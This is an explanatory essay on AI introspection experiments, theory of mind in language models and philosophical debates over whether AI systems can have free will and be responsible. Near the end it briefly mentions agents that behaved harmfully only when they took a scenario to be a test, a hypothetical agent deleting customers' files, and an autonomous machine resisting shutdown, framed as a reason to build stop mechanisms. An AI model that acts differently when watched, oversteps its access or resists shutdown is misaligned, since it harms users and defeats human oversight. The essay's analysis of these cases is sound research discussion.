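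At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. It had to report noticing something before it mentioned the word, so that it couldn't get the answer by reading its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

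The model usually failed to detect the injected concept. After one injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

Another of his experiments resembles the one in which people defended a choice of photograph they hadn't made. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but if he had injected the concept of bread into its activity just beforehand, it tended to accept the word as intentional. It was evidently using its earlier activity, as well as the text, to judge what it had meant. Like the people with the photographs, it could therefore be wrong about why it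 had produced an answer.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer of its network, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 32%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of its coherent answers at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. The models seemed to detect that something was odd and then guess what it was, much as the split-brain patient invented a reason for the shovel.

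Even a model's report that something was odd needs careful interpretation, because at one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen also reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how open models, mainly Gemma3-27B, detect injected disturbances. Some parts of the network produce "no" as the default answer. Other parts react to an unusual disturbance and suppress the first, which lets the model answer "yes". Detecting a disturbance and naming what was injected depend on largely separate parts. Before its makers trained it to be an assistant, the model said yes about 40% of the time whether or not anything was injected. In another model, whose makers released versions from each stage of training,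 the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Models that pass the original test may be detecting anything irregular, rather than injections specifically. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but didn't alter its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the original test, yet they often reported these trials as injections. They still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer.

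This doesn't show that Claude has the same weakness, because Singh and colleagues could not test the models Lindsey used. Detecting irregularities would in any case be a very limited kind of self-model, closer to a phone's battery indicator than to a person imagining her future. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) goes further and argues that no amount of accurate self-reporting makes a system answerable for what it reports, because being answerable is a position within a human practice and not an ability that a test could detect.

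### Answering questions about minds and acting on the answers

Language models have read many versions of the story about Sally and her marble, so a correct answer to it proves little. A better test is whether a model can use what it says about somebody's beliefs. In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues published a set of stories for this purpose. In one, a shopper carries a sealed tube of mouldy crisps to the till. More than 95% of the time, GPT-4o correctly said that people in such stories didn't know the hidden fact. But it correctly predicted what they would do next only about half the time, and it correctly judged their behaviour only about 15% of the time, often treating them as though they should have known.

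Games make the same gap easier to see because the model has to act. In 2025 Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a repeated game in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. When its partner alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing the one it preferred, even though it could predict the alternation when asked. It coordinated much better when the researchers had it predict its partner's choice before every move.

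Matthew Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict another agent "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to that agent "functional" theory of mind. In 2025 they reported that strong open models could predict their partners and still fail to adapt to them, even when the partners used very simple strategies. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), has a section on this "literal–functional gap".

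More modelling of others doesn't always improve coordination. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that agents built on language models coordinated worse when they reasoned about each other at mismatched orders, or depths. Players in level-k models have the same problem. The paper's solution was an agent that estimates its partner's order and adjusts its own.

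GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, so their failures are poor evidence about current ones. The distinction still matters for judging newer results because the social-predictive account requires functional theory of mind. An agent gains by modelling others only if it acts on the model. A system that passed a test of functional theory of mind might represent the other agent's beliefs, or it might only have learned which moves tend to follow which. The same problem arises with the chased mouse and the hunting spider. Passing would also not show that the system applies the same ability to itself.

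### Games that reward randomness

A language model's choice of words can be easy to predict. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B gives "apple" a probability of 97% in response to "Name a word", but only 2.4% in response to "Pick a random word". Llama's most likely answer to "Name a noun, any noun" is "Mountain", at 31%. An observer who had seen a few of Qwen's answers to "Name a word" could predict the next one without running a copy of the model.

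Language models don't always choose randomly when asked to. In 2024 Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg had models produce sequences of coin flips. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed most of the biases that people show in this task, often more strongly, while the older GPT-3.5 was closer to random. The models may have picked up these biases from human text, so human-like coin flips aren't evidence that a model is thinking about an opponent.

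In matching pennies, a model's sampling temperature can matter as much as its network. Suppose the network assigns heads a probability of 51% and tails 49% on every round, whatever has happened before. At a temperature of 1, a matcher who knows this and always shows heads gains 0.02 a round on average. At 0.5, the chance of heads rises to 52% and the average gain to 0.04. At 0, the model shows heads every time and the matcher gains 1 a round. A good mixed strategy may therefore come more from the software that picks the tokens than from anything the model has worked out. A model that can run code could also choose with an ordinary random-number generator.

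To exploit a predictable opponent in rock–paper–scissors, a model has to detect the opponent's pattern and adjust, for example by playing paper against someone who keeps playing rock. The open models that Riemer and colleagues tested often failed to do this. Newer models seem much better. Caroline Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 that frontier models can play repeated rock–paper–scissors with deeper strategies than people use. This is evidence that the models are sensitive to an opponent's patterns, but as with the rats that beat a weak predictor, a system can learn patterns without representing a mind behind them.

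Researchers could test this more directly using the method of Devaine and colleagues. They would have a language model play the same adaptive program twice, describing the program once as an opponent trying to outguess the model and once as a slot machine. If the model did better against the supposed opponent, the description would be affecting its play, though the researchers would still have to check that it wasn't repeating well-known advice for beating people at the game. A newly invented game would make such repetition less likely.

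## Arguments over whether an AI system can have free will

Experiments can measure how well a language model predicts its own answers or adapts to an opponent, but we can't tell from the results whether it has free will unless we know which abilities free will requires. Philosophers and scientists who have considered free will in machines disagree about what those abilities are, though most of the recent ones agree that a machine could have free will without being unpredictable.

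### Minsky's confused machines and McCarthy's robots

In "Matter, Mind and Models" (1965), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that a person answers questions about the world by consulting a model of it in her head. She is part of the world, so the model includes a model of herself, which she consults when someone asks what sort of thing she is. This self-model is too crude to explain how she makes decisions, and Minsky thought people use notions like free will in place of the missing explanation. He noted that people feel no urge to attribute a will to a machine they thoroughly understand. He expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn about free will as people are, because they would also have crude models of themselves.

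Minsky's argument, like Lloyd's later one, explains why a machine might believe it has free will, but not how it could have free will. Today's language models are a poor test of Minsky's prediction, because they may be repeating what people have written about free will.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that useful robots would need free will and that engineers would have to design it in. In "Free Will – Even for Robots" (2000), he distinguished having choices from knowing that one has them. He and Patrick Hayes had proposed a test for having choices in 1969. Under this test, a robot can reach a door if, with its control program disconnected, some series of signals to its motors would take it there, even if the program will never send those signals. To know about its choices, the robot also has to represent something like "I can, but I won't". McCarthy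 thought quite simple programs could do this.

McCarthy and Hayes's test has the same weakness as the conditional analysis of "could have done otherwise". Danielle's arms could pick up the blond puppy if somebody else controlled them, but she can't bring herself to do it. The test leaves out the program that makes the decisions, so it misses anything in the program that would stop the robot from choosing an action.

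### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List gives the most developed argument that an AI system could have free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts on representations of how things are and goals for how they should be.
- Alternative possibilities: more than one course of action is open to it.
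- Causal control: its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would still have acted.

The second condition seems to exclude any computer that runs a deterministic program. List replies, as he does about people, that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a robot at a junction is in one of two detailed internal states. In both, it represents the junction and has the goal of getting home, but a fixed rule sends it left from the first state and right from the second. Only one turn is possible given the detailed state, but a description of just the robot's beliefs and goals leaves both open. List thinks this second level of description is the one that matters for free will.

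A critic may reply that the second turn seems possible only because the description is incomplete, just as a rough description of a coin toss leaves both heads and tails open. List can answer that the coin fails the first condition because it has no beliefs or goals, but an incompatibilist will still object that the robot could only have turned one way.

To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List asks whether we need to treat it as an agent with choices to explain what it does. In an earlier draft, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), List asked whether this was "explanatorily indispensable". In the 2025 version, List asks only for "good explanatory reasons", and treats a successful explanation as evidence that the system is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, whereas Dennett sometimes treated it as the definition of an agent.

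### A thermostat, a drone and a chess computer

A thermostat can seem to meet all three conditions. One could say that it believes the room is at 18 degrees, wants 20, and chooses to turn on the heating, and that if it had wanted 17, it would have left the heating off. But the rule "turn on the heating below 20 degrees" explains everything the thermostat does without mentioning beliefs or choices. List therefore denies that it has free will.

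List contrasts this with an imaginary military drone that patrols a coastline for long periods and responds to threats its designers didn't specify in advance. Suppose it sees two boats at night and flies down to look at one. We would naturally explain this by saying that the drone aims to investigate threats and represented this boat as the more likely threat. To explain why it approached this boat *rather than* the other, we have to treat approaching either boat as an option.

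To check for causal control, an engineer could lower the drone's estimate of how likely the first boat was to be a threat and change nothing else. If the drone then went to the other boat, and if with the original estimate it still went to the first boat in different wind and light, the estimate made the difference to which boat it chose. A description of every calculation in its computer would be far longer and would hide this pattern. If the drone passed these checks, List's test would support the claim that it has free will.

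The chess computer is harder to classify. List says it fails because we can describe it as a fixed rule that assigns a next move to every position. But chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions, so nobody could write the rule out in full. We could instead say that the computer picks the move with the highest score, but that describes it as choosing between options. List acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote. Without a clearer standard for when a non-agential explanation is good enough, it is hard to see why a powerful chess program should fail if his imaginary drone passes.

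### Why List doesn't require unpredictability

List's friends can predict that he will order a soft drink at a restaurant because they know he doesn't like alcohol, but he still chooses the drink. An AI system could be predictable in the same way. On this view, a drone would be no less free if someone ran an exact copy of it to forecast its flight.

List treats explanation only as evidence of agency, so he avoids the problem that Fabre's wasp raises for Agüera y Arcas. If an engineer found a simple rule that predicted everything the drone did, List would lose his evidence that it was an agent. But he could say that the engineer had corrected a mistake and that the drone itself hadn't changed.

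List's conditions also don't require a self-model or theory of mind. A drone that watches for forest fires could meet them without ever representing another mind. This example raises the same doubt about the social part of the social-predictive account as Drescher's comparing machine did.

### Agents built on language models

Frank Martela (2025) applies List's conditions to existing technology and concludes that agents built on language models have "functional free will". According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, his examples are fictional autonomous drones and Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*.

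Voyager, which researchers released in 2023, uses the language model GPT-4 to suggest its next task, write a program to carry it out, and correct the program when it fails. It saves successful programs to reuse. If Voyager has a wooden pickaxe and there is stone nearby, it might decide to mine the stone and make a better pickaxe. Voyager's goals and options explain this decision well, and a list of GPT-4's calculations could not replace that explanation.

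GPT-4 learned from many texts about *Minecraft*, so the main doubt is whether it represents the situation or only continues familiar text. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might develop beliefs because they help it predict, and that whether such a system has them is largely an empirical question. Gurnee and Tegmark found parts of language models that reliably encode places and dates. Their finding makes Martela's conclusion plausible, but it doesn't show that Voyager uses such representations to choose its tasks.

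List broadly agrees with Martela but objects to the word "functional". Martela contrasts functional free will with physical free will, which could suggest that machines have only a lesser version. List thinks that free will exists only at the level of agents and that people therefore have no superior physical kind.

Agüera y Arcas's account is harder for a machine to satisfy, because it requires a self-model as well as theory of mind, randomness, instability and selection. But it doesn't require the machine to be alive. He also rejects the common argument that language models can't adapt as people do because their parameters stay fixed after training. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig pointed to in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from its input. For example, a user can invent a code, show the model a few coded words, and ask it to encode another.

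Agüera y Arcas thinks a creature's private history makes it harder for strangers to predict, and in-context learning lets a model's history affect its answers. Two copies of one model can answer the same question differently if their earlier conversations differed. A model that reasons before answering can also explore several lines of thought and abandon some, which resembles the selection in Jesse's decision about his flight.

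However, the model loses what it learns in this way when the conversation ends, unless other software stores it. The self-model is a bigger problem. A language model may have something like Agüera y Arcas's other ingredients, but Blandfort and Pawar's tests suggest that it knows little about its own tendencies, and there is little evidence that it consults a model of itself when it chooses.

### Keshet: sampling is not choosing

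The computer scientist Joseph Keshet argues that language models don't have free will at all. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, sets out his argument roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs mental states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
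3. This kind of agency is the free will that moral responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no such states and can't regard their actions as their own.
5. Therefore, language models lack this kind of free will and are not morally responsible.

Keshet illustrates the second step with a thermometer. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, because the thought means something to her. Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer.

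Keshet also argues that when software picks a model's words at random, the model hasn't thereby made a choice. If someone asks a model whether to accept a job, the network might give "accept" a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%, and the software might happen to pick "refuse". Keshet is surely right that this pick isn't a decision. He thinks free will requires acting for reasons and owning what one does. His argument doesn't rest on determinism, since he accepts that free will doesn't require indeterminism.

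But the network still had to compute the 60% and 40% probabilities, and any weighing of reasons would have happened in that computation or in the text the model wrote before answering. When a model reasons at length, an early random pick can also introduce an idea that the model later examines and rejects. Chance has a similar role in Dennett's two-stage model.

Keshet replies that such a model selects by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that the model calculates probabilities. A description of a person's nerve cells wouldn't mention reasons either. Keshet also claims that developers don't use sampling during training, but they train many reasoning models by sampling answers and rewarding the good ones. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues more cautiously that we have to consider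 both how a system works and how it behaves to judge whether it is an agent.

His point about commitment is stronger. A model may generate an argument for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in another, without being bound by either position. People are inconsistent too, but someone who makes a promise on Monday can remember it on Friday and feel ashamed of having broken it. A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations can't even remember the promise. Engineers could give it a memory, but they would still need to show that its past promises constrained its later actions.

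### Verschure's six capacities

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure published two papers on free will in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* in November 2026. One of them, *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026), treats free will as a set of abilities for controlling one's behaviour among other agents. Verschure thinks animals first had to deal with what was around them, where and when, and that once there were predators and prey, they also had to work out *who* was there and what those others intended. He argues that agents evolved the ability to model others first, and only later used it to model themselves.

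This is a version of the social-predictive account, but Verschure doesn't think that generating random options to seem unpredictable makes an agent free. He says the options have to come from the agent's own experience, and its needs and norms have to guide the choice between them. He accepts that all this could happen deterministically.

The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* illustrates Verschure's six capacities with the example of someone who finds a wallet while late for work. The table adds his assessment of current AI.

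| Capacity | The person who finds the wallet | Current AI, according to Verschure |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the owner, who is nowhere in sight | Shallow, because training fixes how the system represents things |
| Endogenous drive | Has needs and priorities, such as getting to work | Missing, because people supply the objectives |
| Leeway | Considers several things to do with the wallet | Missing, because the options come from human data and random sampling |
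| Normative self-governance | Takes account of a rule about other people's property | Missing, because people impose the norms and the system can't revise them |
| Diachronic integrity | Acts on commitments that last over time | At best partial, because a longer memory isn't a commitment |
| Experiential ownership | Recognises the action as their own | Missing, because nothing compares intention, action and outcome with a self-model |

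Verschure concludes that no current AI system comes close to meeting all six of his conditions. He proposes that each is necessary for free will, so he would deny that Voyager has it even if it met all of List's conditions. The requirement that a system have its own goals is the hardest part of his position to defend.

### Goals that someone else supplied

Verschure argues that an AI system has no purpose of its own because people give it its objectives through training and instructions. On this view, whatever the system does is an extension of what those people are doing. The AI system Voyager, for instance, explores because researchers told it to discover as many different things as possible.

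Compatibilists can reply that people don't choose their first goals either. A baby doesn't choose to want milk or company, and her genes and upbringing influence much of what she wants later. List points out that if free will required control over everything that shaped a person's character, judges could never hold anyone responsible. A woman can freely pursue a career in medicine even if her parents gave her the ambition, so receiving a goal from someone else doesn't by itself make an agent unfree.

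Another of Verschure's arguments doesn't depend on who set the goals. An animal has to eat and avoid injury to stay alive, and its drives arise from those needs, whereas a chess program is no worse off for losing a game. Farnsworth similarly suggested in 2017 that robots lack free will mainly because they aren't "Kantian wholes", things whose parts exist by means of one another, as in a living body. This distinguishes the baby from the chatbot, although neither chose its first goals.

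But it is unclear why free will should depend on survival. Many robot vacuum cleaners return to their chargers before their batteries run out, and nobody thinks this makes them free. Verschure himself describes the wireless operator Noor Inayat Khan, who refused a chance to leave occupied Paris in 1943, kept transmitting, and died at Dachau. He can explain her choice by counting social needs as well as physical ones. But if needs can include something a person is willing to die for, it is harder to see why a goal that came from training could never count as a need.

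Verschure is also working on AI agents with built-in needs, which engineers would have to choose. If such an agent could have free will, then having goals set by people doesn't by itself rule out free will. It may matter more whether an agent can revise the goals it started with. The woman whose parents wanted her to be a doctor can leave medicine if she finds she hates it, but a system that can never question its objective lacks this freedom, whoever chose the objective.

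### Tests that change the mechanism

An AI system could imitate Verschure's six capacities without having them. The companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026), proposes a set of tests called the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy. Researchers would change a process inside a system and check whether its decisions changed as predicted. They would start by assuming that the system has no autonomy and look for evidence against this.

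One of his equations shows how such a test could work. In his model, an agent feels attraction and aversion to a possible action. The difference between them is its net drive, and conflict is high when both are strong. Among other conditions, the agent acts only if

net drive ≥ *θ* + *η* × conflict

where *θ* is a basic threshold and *η* measures how much conflict raises it. Suppose *θ* is 0.3, *η* is 0.5 and the net drive is 0.5. If conflict is 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 and the agent acts. Researchers could then strengthen attraction and aversion equally, which would leave the net drive at 0.5 but raise the conflict to, say, 0.6. The threshold would now be 0.6, so the agent should hold back and go on considering its options.

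A filter that blocks forbidden actions might make a system follow the same rule as an agent that weighs the rule against other reasons, but raising the conflict wouldn't change what the filter blocks. The test could therefore distinguish two systems that normally behave alike.

Researchers need access to a system's internal processes to run these tests properly. If a company refuses access, they can only put the system in situations designed to have a similar effect, and they may have to record that they couldn't tell whether it has a given capacity. Nobody has yet run the full set of tests on any system. Verschure therefore bases his verdict on current AI on how such systems work, and calls it "diagnostic, not a benchmark run".

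He predicts that a system whose developers supply its rules will match an agent built on his theory at following norms in simple situations, but will fail the tests for drive, leeway and ownership. He says his theory is wrong if such a system fails none of the six tests or all of them.

Verschure also cites incidents from mid-2026 in which AI agents behaved harmfully. In a follow-up, malicious uploads stopped once the scenario was clearly real. He takes this as evidence that the agents were responding to cues about the test and had no norm of their own. That is possible, but a person who steals cars only in video games also behaves differently when the harm is real, and we don't conclude that she has no norms.

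A critic could object that the tests only measure whether a system fits Verschure's theory. Verschure replies that a system with a completely different design could pass, as long as it had the six capacities. This is a fair answer about design, but someone who thinks free will doesn't require one of those capacities, as List thinks it doesn't require drive, has no reason to treat failing the test for that capacity as decisive. Verschure also admits that a manipulated agent could pass, because the tests examine what it can do now and not how it acquired its norms. Pereboom would say that how it acquired them matters most for blame.

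### Agency, free will, responsibility and moral status

Some of these disagreements arise because people use "free will" to mean different things. An agent acts on beliefs and goals. On List's account, it has free will if it also has alternatives and control. It is morally responsible if it can deserve praise or blame, which List thinks requires moral understanding as well. It has moral status if we ought to care about what happens to it for its own sake. The table gives some common views about familiar cases, using List's account of free will.

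| | Agency | Free will | Moral responsibility | Moral status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Newborn baby | Very limited | No | No | Yes |
| Chimpanzee | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Arguably | Disputed | Usually not |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Companies are a useful comparison for AI. List argues that a company can pursue goals and choose between options in ways that aren't just one employee's choices. The philosopher Kendy Hess concludes that companies act freely and are morally responsible. Few people conclude from this that a company can suffer or that closing it down is like killing someone.

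Many philosophers connect moral status with consciousness, which List treats as separate from free will. He thinks a system could have either without the other. Developers would have a reason to avoid hurting a system that could suffer, even if it had no free will. Showing that a system made choices wouldn't be enough to show that its developers could wrong it by switching it off.

### Who is responsible for what an AI system does

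Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its records, and the agent deletes files that customers need. If List is right, the agent may have chosen to delete them, but without moral understanding it doesn't deserve blame. The company and the agent's developers may still deserve blame for giving it too much access or testing it badly.

According to Neuroscience News, Martela thinks that questions of responsibility are shifting from developers to AI systems as the systems become more autonomous, and that developers need to give them a moral compass from the start. The advice to developers is sensible, but functional free will alone doesn't support the claim about responsibility, because List's conditions don't include moral understanding. Even if an AI system shared the blame, its developers would not automatically be less to blame. A hospital that hires a surgeon without checking his record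 is responsible for its own carelessness, however much blame the surgeon deserves.

Keshet holds that responsibility stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions. However, we can't work out which of them is responsible from an argument that the machine isn't. Perhaps each of them took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the deletion. Andreas Matthias called this sort of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. A law could require the company to compensate its customers even if nobody was at fault, but that wouldn't show that anyone deserved blame.

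Verschure thinks investigators should assume human failure unless they have good evidence otherwise. He warns that people can be so impressed by what a system writes that they treat it as an agent and let it take the blame for its makers' mistakes. In the 2026 incidents, he says, the harm depended on an open channel the designers didn't know about. He says some responsibility could eventually pass to machines, but he doesn't offer a theory of legal liability.

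Verschure also expects that a machine that passed his tests might resist being switched off, because an agent with needs of its own could treat this as a threat. He therefore wants its developers to include a way to stop it and some rules that it can't unlearn, and to test these safeguards separately from its autonomy. The developers would be responsible for making sure that people could still stop it.
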